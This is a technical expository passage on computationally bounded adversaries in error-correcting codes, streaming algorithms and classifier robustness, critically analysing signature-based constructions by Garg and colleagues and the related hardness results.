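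One way to weaken these assumptions is to let the defender compute more than the attacker. Guruswami and Smith fix a bound such as N³ on the size of the attacker's circuit, where N is the length of the codeword, and build a code whose encoder and decoder use more computation than that. Their decoder returns a short list, at the best rate possible even for random noise, and the parties share no secret. They argue that natural processes "may be mercurial, but are not computationally intensive", which seems reasonable for noise on a cable but is less reassuring when the attacker is a person. Silbak and Wichs object that the attacker in such schemes has too little computing power to run the decoder, and that anyone who can run it can also find errors that defeat it.

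### Bit flips

For binary codes without secrets or counters, bounding the attacker allows a higher rate but doesn't increase the largest fraction of errors they can detect or correct. Silbak and Wichs (2025), in *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World*, explain that an efficient attacker can encode a random second message. With noticeable probability, its codeword differs from the original in at most half of the bits. The attacker can then substitute this codeword to defeat detection, or send a word halfway between the two to defeat correction. Binary codes of constant rate therefore can't detect errors in more than 1/2 of the bits or correct errors in more than 1/4.

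Below those limits the improvement can be large. A code that detects errors in nearly half of its bits needs a rate close to 0 against unbounded attackers, but can have a rate close to 1 against efficient ones. For codes that correct errors in nearly a quarter of their bits, the rate rises from about 0 to 0.037, so a codeword of 10,000 bits can carry 370 bits of message instead of almost none. Better list-decoding algorithms might raise this to about 1,880 bits, the limit for random noise.

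The assumptions behind these binary codes have quickly become more standard. Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev needed a hash function that cryptographers know how to build only in an idealized model. Silbak and Wichs based their codes on learning with errors, a standard lattice problem, but only for attackers who choose the message before they see the public seed. To handle attackers who see the seed first, Silbak and Wichs had to assume that a new and little-studied hash function was secure. *Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions* (Lu, Silbak and Wichs, 2025) handles those attackers too, under any of several standard assumptions.

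### Counting distinct items while the attacker watches

Streaming algorithms provide an example in which the defender has no secrets and nobody encodes the input. A streaming algorithm reads a long sequence of updates once, using much less memory than the data would fill, and answers a question about the data so far. Here each update inserts or deletes an item, and the question is how many distinct items have a nonzero count. In *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model*, Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues (2022) let the attacker see the algorithm's entire memory and all its past random choices before choosing each update. The attacker wins if any answer falls outside the permitted error.

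Against an unbounded attacker, the algorithm can't save a significant amount of memory. This follows from applying an argument by Ajtai and colleagues to this task. Ana and Ben each have a set of items from a list of n, and they want to know whether the sets are equal. Without randomness, Ana has to send Ben about n bits so that he can distinguish all the sets she might have. But suppose a streaming algorithm with less memory withstands every unbounded attacker. Ana runs it while inserting her items and sends Ben the contents of its memory. Ben continues the run while deleting his items. The final count is zero exactly when the sets are equal, so even an estimate that is only within some fixed factor of the truth tells them the answer.

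The algorithm may use randomness, but Ana and Ben can remove it. An unbounded attacker who saw the memory would choose the worst set for Ben. Since the algorithm is usually correct even then, at least one memory state must usually lead to the right answer, whatever set Ben has. Ana searches for such a state and sends it, and Ben tries every random choice and takes the majority answer. This would let them compare their sets without randomness by sending fewer than n bits, which is impossible.

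Ajtai and colleagues showed that for streams with insertions only, memory must grow in proportion to n for estimates within a particular constant factor. *White-Box Adversarial Streaming Lower Bounds beyond Two-Party Communication* (Efremenko, Kol and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to every constant factor.

An attacker limited to efficient computation is easier to withstand than an unbounded one. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, present an algorithm by Ajtai and colleagues that estimates how many distinct items are present after a stream of insertions and deletions. It divides the n possible items into blocks of n^ε items each and draws one random matrix A for all the blocks to share. The matrix has integer entries from 0 to q − 1, a column for each item in a block, and far fewer rows than columns. For each block, the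 algorithm stores a short vector, adding an item's column for each insertion and subtracting it for each deletion, modulo q. Its estimate is the number of blocks whose vector is nonzero. As long as every block that contains items has a nonzero vector, the true count is between the estimate and n^ε times the estimate.

To fool the algorithm, the attacker has to bring the vector of a non-empty block back to zero. Suppose that A has a single row with the entries 3 and 5, and that q = 7. Inserting the first item three times and the second once gives 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14, which leaves remainder 0, so the block looks empty although it holds two distinct items. Such combinations also exist for the matrices the algorithm uses, but finding one means solving the Short Integer Solution problem: given a random matrix A, find a non-zero vector z of small whole numbers with Az = 0 modulo q. Cryptographers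 have proved that, for suitable parameters, solving this problem on random matrices is at least as hard as approximating the shortest vector in the worst case over all lattices. The algorithm's security therefore rests on a worst-case assumption.

With a trillion possible items, blocks of a million items and 251 rows, the vectors and the matrix take about 500 million numbers, compared with a trillion counters for an exact answer. But the estimate may be too low by a factor of up to a million. Without deletions, one bit per block would give the same accuracy against every attacker, so hardness helps here only because the stream allows deletions. With deletions, no algorithm using sublinear memory can guarantee any approximation factor against an unbounded attacker, so the result still separates bounded from unbounded attackers at equal accuracy. The result also holds when the attacker has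 complete white-box access.

### How far the comparison with classifiers goes

Most parts of a coding scheme have a counterpart in classification.

| Coding | Classification |
|---|---|
| Message | Label |
| Codeword | Input |
| Channel | Attacker |
| Number of errors | Perturbation budget |
| Decoder | Classifier |
| Error detection | Tamper detection |

In error correction, a sender chooses codewords that are far apart and adds a signature or a hash before the attacker sees anything. Classifying photographs involves no such encoder. The pixels of a cat picture come from light reflected by the cat, so there is no reason to expect them to contain a hash.

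Classification would hardly need computational hardness if a sender could encode the label anywhere in the image. A CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits, and four bits are enough to specify one of its ten labels. The sender could use an ordinary code with a rate close to zero, and the receiver would read the label correctly even if an unbounded attacker flipped nearly a quarter of the bits. Hardness helps in coding mainly when the sender wants to send a lot of information or survive more errors than that. Images have plenty of room for redundancy, but a classifier's designers don't control what the images contain.

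The streaming example is closer to classification in this respect, because the defender takes the data as it comes and puts the randomness into his own algorithm. But the right answer in streaming is an exact function of the stream, so a defender with enough memory could compute it and be safe from any attacker, however powerful. The designer of an image classifier has no formula for the true label, even with unlimited memory. If he controls the source of the inputs, he can encode them himself, for instance by attaching signatures. Otherwise, the natural data would already have to contain the redundancy that an encoder would add.

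## Signing the input: a classifier that rejects tampering

Garg and colleagues add this redundancy to the data itself. They start with any classification problem with d-bit inputs and any classifier h for it. The classifier has a small ordinary risk α, but an unbounded attacker who flips b bits can make it err far more often. They leave h unchanged and attach a digital signature to every input. A new classifier checks the signature before passing the input to h.

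### One key for every input

In the simplest version, whoever produces the data holds a signing key sk, and the classifier contains the matching verification key vk. Each input x becomes a pair (x, σ), where σ is a signature on x, and the label stays the same. The classifier outputs h(x) if σ is valid for x and the rejection symbol ⊥ if it isn't.

An attacker gains nothing by replacing σ with another valid signature on the same x, because the classifier still outputs h(x). If he changes x to x′, he needs a valid signature on x′, and an efficient attacker can't forge one.

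This is a good way to protect data, but it fails as a learning problem. A learner is supposed to work from labelled examples, and here it would also need vk. Garg and colleagues object that if the learner may receive extra information, it might as well receive the description of a robust classifier, which leaves nothing to learn. Also, only the holder of sk can produce fresh examples, so outsiders can't run the security game to check a claimed break. The definition of computational robustness causes a further problem, because with one fixed key pair, some small circuit has sk built in, like the string s in the 20-bit example, and can sign anything.

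### A fresh key in every example

The actual construction generates a new key pair for each example:

1. Draw a labelled example (x, y) from the original distribution.
2. Generate a signing key sk and a verification key vk.
3. Sign x with sk to get σ, and discard sk.
4. Encode vk with an error-correcting code, which gives a codeword [vk] of n bits.
5. Output the input (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y.

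Anyone who can sample the original data can carry out these steps, and the learner no longer needs a separate key. But vk is now part of the input, and if it were unprotected, an attacker could replace it with a key whose signing key he knows and then sign whatever he liked. The code prevents this by leaving the decoded key unchanged as long as he flips at most er·n bits, where er is the fraction of flipped bits that the decoder can always correct.

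The new classifier follows the rule

h_n(x, σ, c) = h(x) if σ is a valid signature on x under the key Decode(c), and ⊥ otherwise.

The classifier contains no secret, so white-box access to it doesn't help the attacker. The only secret is sk, which is discarded before he sees the example.

The main theorem of Garg and colleagues has two halves. Write ℓ(n) for the length of the signature. For every polynomial s(n) there is a negligible function such that

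AdvRisk_{er·n, s}(h_n) ≤ α + negl(n),

while for unbounded attackers

AdvRisk_{b+ℓ(n)}(h_n) ≥ AdvRisk_b(h).

So an efficient attacker with budget er·n can cause an error rate essentially no higher than the ordinary error rate of h. A computationally unbounded attacker with ℓ(n) extra flips does at least as well as against h without a signature.

The two halves give a separation at the same budget only if b + ℓ(n) is at most er·n, so the signature has to be short. The bit-by-bit signature described earlier reveals a secret string of perhaps 256 bits for every bit of the message, so it is far too long for an image. Garg and colleagues therefore hash the message first and use signatures whose length is only a power of log n. To get signatures this short, they assume one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. Ordinary one-way functions would allow signatures of length n^0.1, for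 example, which still give a separation, but a smaller one.

### Why an efficient attack would be a forgery

Suppose an efficient attacker receives (x, σ, [vk]) and returns (x′, σ′, c′) after at most er·n flips.

If x′ = x, the classifier outputs h(x) or ⊥. The attacker can win only if h(x) is wrong, which has probability α. Honest signatures always pass the check, so the classifier never rejects an untampered input, and its ordinary risk is exactly α.

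If x′ ≠ x, the decoder still recovers vk, because c′ differs from [vk] in at most er·n places. The classifier then rejects unless σ′ is a valid signature on x′ under vk. The signer used the matching signing key only once, to sign x, so any pair (x′, σ′) that passes is a forgery.

The remaining step is to show that an efficient attacker rarely gets this far. The proof turns him into a forger, who attacks the signature scheme as follows:

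1. He draws (x, y) from the original distribution and asks the signer for a signature on x.
2. He receives σ and vk, encodes vk, and gives the attacker the input (x, σ, [vk]) with its label.
3. He copies x′ and σ′ from the attacker's answer.

The attacker may also query the classifier or draw fresh examples. The forger can answer both requests by running h_n and generating new examples with his own keys. This takes only polynomially more computation than the attacker uses. If the attacker won with some x′ ≠ x more than negligibly often, the forger would break the signature scheme. Adding the two cases gives α + negl(n).

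In this argument, Garg and colleagues assume that h is efficient and that an efficient program can sample the original data. Without such a sampling program, they have to assume that the signatures stay secure even against a forger with access to samples of the data.

The proof doesn't depend on how many bits of x the attacker changed. It would still work if he replaced the whole image, as long as he left the coded key nearly intact. It doesn't depend on the robustness of h either, since an efficient attacker never gets h to label a changed image.

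### Why an unbounded attacker succeeds

The unbounded attacker first looks for an x′ within b flips of x that h labels wrongly. If there is one, he tries all 2^ℓ(n) possible signatures until he finds one that is valid for x′ under vk, which must exist because the signing key can produce it. He replaces x with x′ and σ with the new signature, and leaves the coded key unchanged. This takes at most b flips in the image and ℓ(n) in the signature. The check succeeds, and h_n outputs the wrong label h(x′). So he wins on every example where he could have beaten h with b flips.

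Suppose, for example, that the inputs are images of 28 × 28 pixels, each black or white, for a total of 784 bits. Suppose also that h misclassifies 2% of them and that an unbounded attacker can fool it on 90% with 10 pixel flips. The signature has 384 bits. The verification key has 768 bits, which the code turns into 10,000, and the decoder can correct any 1,000 flips in those. The whole input has 11,168 bits, about 90% of which are the coded key.

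An unbounded attacker needs at most 10 + 384 = 394 flips to reach a risk of 90%. The average is about 202, since roughly half the bits of the old signature are already right. Finding the new signature by trying every possibility could take up to 2³⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵, checks. An efficient attacker may well know which 10 pixels to flip, since nothing makes adversarial examples of h hard to find. But he can't produce the new signature, so the risk stays at about 2% even with 1,000 flips.

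With a much larger budget, the attacker doesn't need a forgery. The codewords of two unrelated keys differ in about 5,000 places, and the decoder will correct the last 1,000, so he can install his own key with about 4,000 flips. He can then sign an adversarial example with about 200 more. Between 1,000 and 4,000 flips, success depends on finding a key of his own whose codeword is unusually close to [vk].

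### From one classifier to every efficient learner

So far the result concerns a single classifier, h_n. A defender might be able to train a different one on the same data that withstands unbounded attackers as well, and then he would have no use for computational hardness. To deal with this, Garg and colleagues choose the original problem more carefully. They call a problem robust-hard for a budget b(n) if every polynomial-time learner produces a classifier that an unbounded attacker with this budget fools almost always. If the original problem is robust-hard for a sublinear budget, they conclude:

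- For every polynomial-time learner L, AdvRisk_{b+ℓ(n)}(L) ≥ 1 − negl(n).
- The particular classifiers h_n have risk at most α + negl(n) against every efficient attacker with budget er·n.

A task from Degwekar and colleagues shows how this can happen. It uses a pseudorandom function F_k, whose output bits look random to any efficient algorithm that doesn't know the key k. To make an example with label y, draw a random string z and output

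(y, Encode(z, F_k(z) ⊕ y)),

where ⊕ flips the bit F_k(z) if y is 1. A learner soon notices that the first bit is the label. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, also describe this device of adding a coordinate that gives the label away. The resulting classifier has perfect ordinary accuracy, and flipping one bit fools it every time.

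The second part of the input also determines the label, but only someone who knows k can work out the label from it. To an efficient learner, an input whose first bit has been flipped looks exactly like a genuine input with the opposite label, so the learner can't train a classifier to reject it without also rejecting genuine inputs. If the learner's classifier errs on a fraction r of clean inputs, flipping the first bit fools it on a fraction of about 1 − r.

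With signatures added, an efficient attacker can no longer flip the first bit undetected, because it is part of the signed message. An unbounded attacker can flip it, find a signing key that matches vk and sign the result. This attack takes at most 1 + ℓ(n) flips and defeats every efficiently learned classifier, including those that ignore the signature.

The first statement covers only classifiers that an efficient learner can find. A classifier that withstands unbounded attackers does exist for this task. It has k built in, decodes the second part and computes the label from it. Degwekar and colleagues show that such a classifier can be efficient and tolerate flips in an eighth of the bits of their original, unsigned input, but no efficient learner can find it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out robust classifiers altogether for a task such as image recognition, where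 people themselves seem to be robust classifiers.

The bound 1 − negl(n) is too strong for tasks with two equally common labels, because a learner can ignore the data and always output 0, and no attack can raise the risk of that classifier above 1/2. Degwekar and colleagues prove that accuracy under attack is at most 1/2 + negl(n), so for their tasks the first statement should say 1/2 − negl(n). A bound close to 1 for every learner would require a great many labels, for instance by joining many independent copies of the task and using the whole string of bits as the label. The correction makes little practical difference, since a learned classifier with 1% ordinary risk still has about 99% risk under attack.

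The later *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) limits the size of the classifier instead of the learner's running time. The label is a random bit, and only that bit is signed. The construction adds a second way to recover the label, which depends on a long random string P that is fixed for the task. Each input also contains a random string u and the label masked by the parity of the bits of P at the positions where u has a 1. An error-correcting code protects u and the masked label.

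A classifier that stores P can remove the mask, and it withstands even unbounded attackers. However long the learner runs, a classifier that stores far fewer bits than P has can't predict the parity, so it has to rely on the signed bit, which an unbounded attacker can replace. Against efficient attackers, a constant-size classifier that checks the signature is enough, so in this task computational hardness reduces the memory the defender needs.

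### Attacks that the theorem permits

Anyone can make h_n reject any input by flipping one pixel, because the signature then no longer matches. This doesn't count as a win in the game. But Chen and colleagues want to penalize the rejection of small changes, and by that standard h_n is close to the worst case. Dust on a lens or image compression would also cause rejection, without any attacker.

Researchers who design watermarks for text written by language models face the same problem. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) attributes it to the "inherent fragility of digital signatures", and *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines signatures that remain valid after small changes to the message. Such signatures would prevent rejections over a single changed pixel. But an attacker can make any change the signature tolerates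 without forging anything, so h itself has to be robust to those changes. If h is reliable up to 3 flips and vulnerable at 10, a signature that tolerates 3 flips would be useful, but one that tolerates 10 would make the original attack possible again.

The classifier also accepts inputs from anyone. An attacker can take an adversarial example for h, generate a key pair, sign the example and attach the coded key. The input passes every check, and h mislabels it. This doesn't count as a win in the game, because the new key is too far from the one in the example he was given. The guarantee therefore covers someone who alters a message in transit, but not a spammer who writes the message himself.

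The version with one global key doesn't have this weakness, since only the holder of sk can sign. Garg and colleagues gave up that protection when they turned the scheme into a proper learning problem. Even a global key doesn't protect against an attacker who acts before the signing. If he puts stickers on a stop sign, an uncompromised camera will still produce a valid signature for the picture.

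### Encoding the image instead of signing it

The most serious objection is that the data source didn't need cryptography. If it can attach thousands of bits to each input, it can attach an error-correcting encoding of the image. The classifier then decodes the image and applies h to it. This classifier never rejects an input, and its risk is α against any attacker who changes no more than the code can correct, even one with unlimited computing power. Like signing, encoding doesn't require the source to know the label.

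In the numerical example, this takes almost no extra capacity. The 10,000-bit codeword carries a 768-bit key, and a code of the same length could carry the image's 784 bits and still correct 1,000 flips. The source could then leave out the signature.

Signing saves some space for larger images. The signature and the coded key take up 10,384 bits regardless of image size. A standard code that corrects 1,000 flips adds at most 16,000 check bits to a CIFAR-10 image of 24,576 bits, and about 20,000 to an image of a million bits. Signing therefore needs roughly half as many extra bits for the larger image, but it only detects the changes, while the code repairs them. Computational hardness can also improve the codes themselves, as it did for messages sent over a bounded channel, but again this only reduces the redundancy needed, and a source must still add it.

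Garg and colleagues respond to the charge of artificiality by saying that they set out to prove existence, and that nobody had previously proved that hardness could help robust learning at all. Their definition also supports them because it fixes the data distribution before the learner arrives. The learner receives (x, σ, [vk]) and can't ask for an encoded image instead. With the distribution fixed, no efficient learner on the robust-hard tasks can do as well against unbounded attackers as h_n does against efficient ones. Proposing a better encoding changes the task, so it doesn't refute the theorem.

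It does greatly reduce the theorem's practical value. Anyone using the construction would have to control the source of the data, and could then usually choose the code. The main exception is when an attacker can change as much of the input as they like. No code can withstand that, but a signature still exposes the change if the classifier already knows the key. This is ordinary authentication, though, and it requires the global key that had to be dropped from the learning problem.

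Garg and colleagues also suggest that computational robustness might extend to more natural tasks, because there are exponentially many ways to tamper with a high-dimensional input. This is weak evidence, because attacks on ordinary neural networks succeed in search spaces just as large. The theorem applies even if an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples of h in seconds, since only the signature on the input makes h_n hard to attack.

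## A signature construction in which the classifier must always answer

A classifier that rejects suspicious inputs is useful only if its user can do without an answer. Garg and colleagues give the example of a system that reads traffic signs in real time and must output a label even when an image looks wrong. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so it can't wait for a person to check the image. A default action for rejected images, such as braking, doesn't solve the problem, because rejection then amounts to one more label, and anyone who can cause it by flipping a single pixel can make the car brake.

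The rejecting construction is no longer robust if the classifier must always answer. If the classifier outputs h(x′) when the signature is invalid, the attacker can use an ordinary adversarial example for h without forging a signature. If it outputs a fixed label instead, the attacker can cause an error on every input with another label by flipping one bit to invalidate the signature. Tramèr's conversion of rejecting classifiers into always-answering ones doesn't solve this, since it can fail for classifiers that are only computationally robust.

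An error-correcting encoding of the image would again make hardness unnecessary, so Garg and colleagues instead make the label itself depend on a signature.

### How the data and the classifier work

In the new task, the label is 1 exactly when the attached signature is valid. To produce an example:

1. Draw a string x and a label y from a distribution in which 0 and 1 are equally common.
2. Generate a fresh signing key sk and verification key vk.
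3. If y = 1, sign x with sk to get σ. If y = 0, let σ be a random string of the same length that is not a valid signature on x.
4. Encode x and vk with an error-correcting code, which gives codewords [x] and [vk] of n bits each.
5. Output the input ([x], σ, …, σ, [vk]), which contains n copies of σ, with the label y.

The classifier h_n decodes x and vk and checks every copy of the signature. It outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid for x under vk, and 0 otherwise. It makes no errors on untampered inputs, and it contains no secret that a white-box attacker could read.

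The extra redundancy protects valid signatures from damage. If x were not encoded, flipping one of its bits would invalidate every copy of the signature σ. With only one copy, flipping a bit of σ would usually invalidate it. In the rejecting construction, such damage led only to a rejection, but here it would change the classifier's output from 1 to 0.

### Proof for each label

As before, ℓ(n) is the length of the signature and er is the fraction of flipped bits that the decoder can always correct. The theorem states that for every polynomial s(n) there is a negligible function such that

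AdvRisk_{er·n, s}(h_n) ≤ negl(n),

while for unbounded attackers

AdvRisk_{ℓ(n)}(h_n) ≥ 1/2.

With short signatures, ℓ(n) is smaller than er·n for large n, so the two bounds give a separation at the same budget.

Suppose first that the label is 1. The attacker has at most er·n flips, and er is below 1/4 for codes on bits, so he can change fewer than a quarter of the n copies. The decoder still recovers x and vk, the classifier finds an intact signature, and it outputs 1. This argument doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power, so an unbounded attacker fails as well.

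If the label is 0, the attacker has to write a valid signature on x under vk into one of the copies. An efficient attacker who could do this would give us a forger:

1. The forger receives vk and draws (x, y). He gives up if y = 1.
2. If y = 0, he draws a random σ, builds the input and hands it to the attacker.
3. He checks the n signatures that come back, and outputs x with any that is valid.

All the attacker's wins come from inputs with label 0. If he wins 10% of rounds, the forger therefore succeeds about 10% of the time, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme. (The proof that Garg and colleagues published swaps the two labels in places.)

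An unbounded attacker can try all 2^ℓ(n) possible signatures and write a valid one over the first copy, which takes at most ℓ(n) flips. Under this attack h_n outputs 1 for every input, so it is wrong on every input with label 0, which is half of them. Garg and colleagues remark that a risk of 1/2 makes the classifier's decisions meaningless, since a coin toss does equally well.

The forger never asks for a signature on any message, so a one-way function f can replace the signature scheme. The source draws a random string r, leaves out x, and encodes f(r) in place of vk. It then attaches n copies of r for label 1, or n copies of a string that f doesn't map to f(r) for label 0. The same proof works, except that an efficient attacker would have to invert f.

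### A majority vote on the same data

The theorem concerns the particular classifier h_n. Another classifier for the same data could take a majority vote at each bit position to combine the n copies into one signature, then check that signature once.

For example, take five copies of a four-bit signature. The only valid signature on x is 1011, but the label is 0 and every copy is 0110. An unbounded attacker flips three bits to turn the first copy into 1011. The classifier h_n finds this valid copy and wrongly outputs 1. In the vote, the other four copies outnumber the first wherever they differ, so the result is still 0110 and the classifier that uses the vote correctly outputs 0. To change the result to 1011, the attacker would have to flip nine bits, one in each of three copies at each of three positions.

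With n copies of the signature, an attacker must flip about n/2 bits to change even one bit of the majority vote. The budget er·n is less than n/4, so the vote always returns the original σ. The decoder also recovers the original x and vk. The classifier therefore checks exactly what the source produced, and its risk is 0 even against unbounded attackers. At the same budget, h_n withstands only efficient attackers.

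With the sizes from the previous section (384-bit signatures, 10,000-bit codewords and 1,000 correctable flips), the input contains 10,000 copies of the signature and has 3,860,000 bits. An unbounded attacker defeats h_n with at most 384 flips. The average is about 192, or one input bit in 20,000. The attacker would need 5,000 flips to tie the vote at even one position.

Instead of voting, the defender could keep the separate checks and require more than one valid copy. The table gives the risk for four rules at a budget of 1,000 flips.

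| The classifier outputs 1 if | Efficient attacker | Unbounded attacker |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 copy is valid (h_n) | about 0 | 50% |
| at least 1,001 copies are valid | 0 | 0 |
| all 10,000 copies are valid | 50% | 50% |
| the voted signature is valid | 0 | 0 |

A thousand flips can change at most 1,000 copies, so they can't produce 1,001 valid signatures on an input with label 0, and they leave at least 9,000 valid ones on an input with label 1. Requiring all copies to be valid would be too strict, since anyone can spoil one copy by overwriting it with random bits.

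None of these rules is safe far beyond 1,000 flips. Decoding may fail at 1,001 flips in the encoded key, and a classifier that then finds no valid signature outputs 0. An attacker who causes this wins on inputs with label 1 without forging a signature. The rejecting classifier would have output ⊥, which doesn't count as a win for the attacker.

A robust classifier exists for this task because any two inputs with different labels differ in more than 2·er·n bits. If they share x and vk, their signatures differ in at least one bit, and the n copies turn this into at least n differences. Otherwise, the code ensures that their codewords differ in more than 2·er·n bits. So no string is within er·n bit flips of two inputs with different labels, and the label of the original input is always determined. The majority vote computes this label quickly.

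### One classifier or the whole task

The theorem of Garg and colleagues is correct, because it claims a separation only for h_n. But it provides little evidence that hardness can help a defender, because the defender can do better without hardness. He can replace "at least 1" with "at least 1,001", or take a vote, which also cuts the number of signature checks from as many as 10,000 to one. The toy classifier at the start had the same weakness, since the defender could delete its extra rule.

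The result for the rejecting construction is stronger because it covers every efficient learner on suitably chosen tasks. On those tasks, the known classifier that withstands unbounded attackers contains a secret key. The majority vote needs no secret key, and anyone who knows the data format can write it down without seeing any training examples, so the corresponding statement about all efficient learners is false here.

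Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, overlook this distinction when they write that Garg and colleagues build classifiers that resist polynomial-time attackers "although no classifier is robust against unbounded ones". The majority vote is a counterexample in the always-answering construction, as is the classifier with the secret key in the rejecting construction.

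The always-answering construction also can't be added to an arbitrary classification problem, unlike the rejecting one. The source has to know the label, because it signs x only if the label is 1. It could instead attach 10,000 copies of the label. A majority vote over those copies would withstand 4,999 flips, even by a computationally unbounded attacker, and the input would be 10,000 bits long instead of 3,860,000.

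A separation for a whole task is still possible when the classifier must always answer. The hash-based codes of Silbak and Wichs provide one if we treat decoding as classification and the whole message as the label. One such code encodes messages of 600 symbols as codewords of 1,000 symbols, over an alphabet of size q. For any fixed seed, grouping the q⁶⁰⁰ messages by the first 500 symbols of their codewords gives at most q⁵⁰⁰ groups. As in the argument for the Singleton bound, an attacker can turn any two codewords in a group into the same word with at most 250 changes to each, and the decoder must then be wrong for at least one of them.

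At most one message in each group can therefore be safe from an unbounded attacker who can change up to 250 symbols. The safe messages make up at most a fraction q⁻¹⁰⁰ of all messages, so every decoder has a risk of almost 1 against this attacker, including decoders that nobody could find or run efficiently. Yet the decoder of Silbak and Wichs withstands efficient attackers who change nearly 400 symbols, without rejecting any input.

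This is a stronger separation than either signature construction provides, but the task is even further from recognizing traffic signs. It has q⁶⁰⁰ labels, the budget counts changed symbols from a very large alphabet instead of changed bits, and the source has to encode every message. The construction works because codewords with different labels lie close together and differ recognizably only in their hashes. In the signature task, the n copies keep the two labels far apart, which protects valid signatures from damage but also makes the majority vote possible.

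## What hardness such robustness implies: the win-win theorems

The signature constructions assume that one-way functions exist, which is unproved. Garg and colleagues proved that a defender needs some assumption of this kind, because if efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unbounded ones, then NP contains problems that are hard on average. In a related theorem, Degwekar and colleagues derived one-way functions from tasks where robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn.

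### Turning attacks into formulas

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The standard example is satisfiability, where the task is to find values that make a formula true, given a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Garg and colleagues define a hard sampler as an efficient program that generates formulas which have a solution with probability 1 − negl(n), but for which every efficient algorithm finds a solution with only negligible probability.

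Their theorem says that a hard sampler exists under these conditions:

- Efficient attackers have a risk of at most α, up to a negligible term.
- Unbounded attackers with the same budget have a risk of at least β, and β − α is at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p.
- Efficient programs can draw labelled examples, train and run the classifier, and check whether a change is within the budget.

Suppose that α = 0.05, β = 0.45 and n = 100. The sampler trains a classifier h, draws an example (x, y) and writes a formula that is true exactly when some x′ wins the security game. To do this, it treats h as a circuit and introduces a variable for each bit of x′ and for the output of each gate. An "and" gate with inputs a and b and output g becomes

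(¬g ∨ a) ∧ (¬g ∨ b) ∧ (g ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b),

which is true only if g has the correct value. Further gates count the changed bits and compare h(x′) with y. If h takes a majority vote over three bits and the attacker may flip one, the formula for x = 110 has the solution x′ = 100, while the formula for x = 111 has none. For a classifier that may reject, the formula also has to exclude rejected inputs. Garg and colleagues leave this out of their proof, and without it anyone could satisfy the formula for a signed image by flipping one pixel.

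At least 45% of these formulas have a solution. An efficient algorithm finds one for at most 5% of them, because every solution contains an x′ that wins the game. This is too weak for a hard sampler, which needs nearly all formulas to have solutions and efficient algorithms to solve almost none. Asking for solutions to many formulas at once would reduce both percentages. With ten formulas, for example, all ten might have solutions only 0.03% of the time.

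Garg and colleagues therefore use a threshold. With ε = β − α = 0.4, the sampler draws n/ε² = 625 formulas and combines them into a single formula that is true if at least a quarter of them (157) are solved. On average, about 281 have solutions, and the chance that fewer than 157 do is at most e^(−n/4), or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

An efficient solver can solve only about 31 of the 625 on average, but its successes may be unevenly spread. It might solve nothing in four batches out of five and a quarter of the formulas in the fifth. It can't do better than that. Someone attacking a single example could hide its formula at a random position among 624 that he generates himself, then run the solver on the whole batch. The solver can't tell which formula matters, so whenever it solves the batch, it solves that formula with probability at least 1/4. If it solved more than 20% of batches, he would win the game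 more than 5% of the time. (Garg and colleagues prove a looser general bound of 1 − ε/3, which is 87% here.)

In the last step, the sampler outputs 2n/ε = 500 independent batches, and the solver must solve all of them. If its successes were independent, it would do so with probability 0.2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁵⁰. Its successes may be correlated, but Yao's 1982 amplification theorem implies that any efficient solver's chance of solving every batch still becomes negligible as n grows.

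| Formula | Has a solution | Efficient algorithm finds one |
|---|---|---|
| One attack | at least 45% | at most 5% |
| A quarter of 625 attacks | all but 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | at most 20% |
| 500 such batches | all but 7 × 10⁻⁹ | negligible |

### The attacker must see the classifier

The proof works only if α bounds the risk against white-box attackers, because the formula contains the whole classifier. The definition of Garg and colleagues gives attackers black-box access by default. In the earlier example with a secret padding string s, a limit on queries alone kept the risk close to 5%, while an unbounded attacker with enough flips always won. That gap needs no assumption, and it doesn't imply a hard sampler, because anyone who reads the formula can read s in it. If the theorem covered black-box attackers, the gap would imply a hard sampler, and a few lines of arithmetic would settle P versus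 NP. A defender whose training produces a secret can therefore get a gap without computational hardness, as long as the secret stays hidden.

With white-box access, proving a separation without assumptions would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could solve all of the sampler's formulas. Nobody is close to proving P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". For now, anyone who wants to prove a separation has to assume some kind of hardness.

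Recent work on satisfiability doesn't change this. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. The announced algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so a hard sampler may still exist. The algorithm also has no practical use in attacks, because Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

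### Why hard formulas don't yet give a one-way function

Cryptography needs hard problems that can be generated together with their solutions, since the holder of a key must be able to do what others can't. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, by Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, explains that one-way functions are equivalent to the ability to generate such problems. Given a one-way function f, one can draw a random r, publish f(r) as the problem, and keep r as the solution. Conversely, if an efficient program uses random bits to produce a hard problem together with its solution, then the function from the random bits to the problem is one-way. Anyone who could invert it would find bits that produce the same problem, and could run the program on them to get a solution.

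The sampler of Garg and colleagues produces a problem, consisting of h, x and y, but not its solution, an x′ that fools h. An attacker who recovered the sampler's random bits would learn how it trained h and drew x, but would still have to search for x′.

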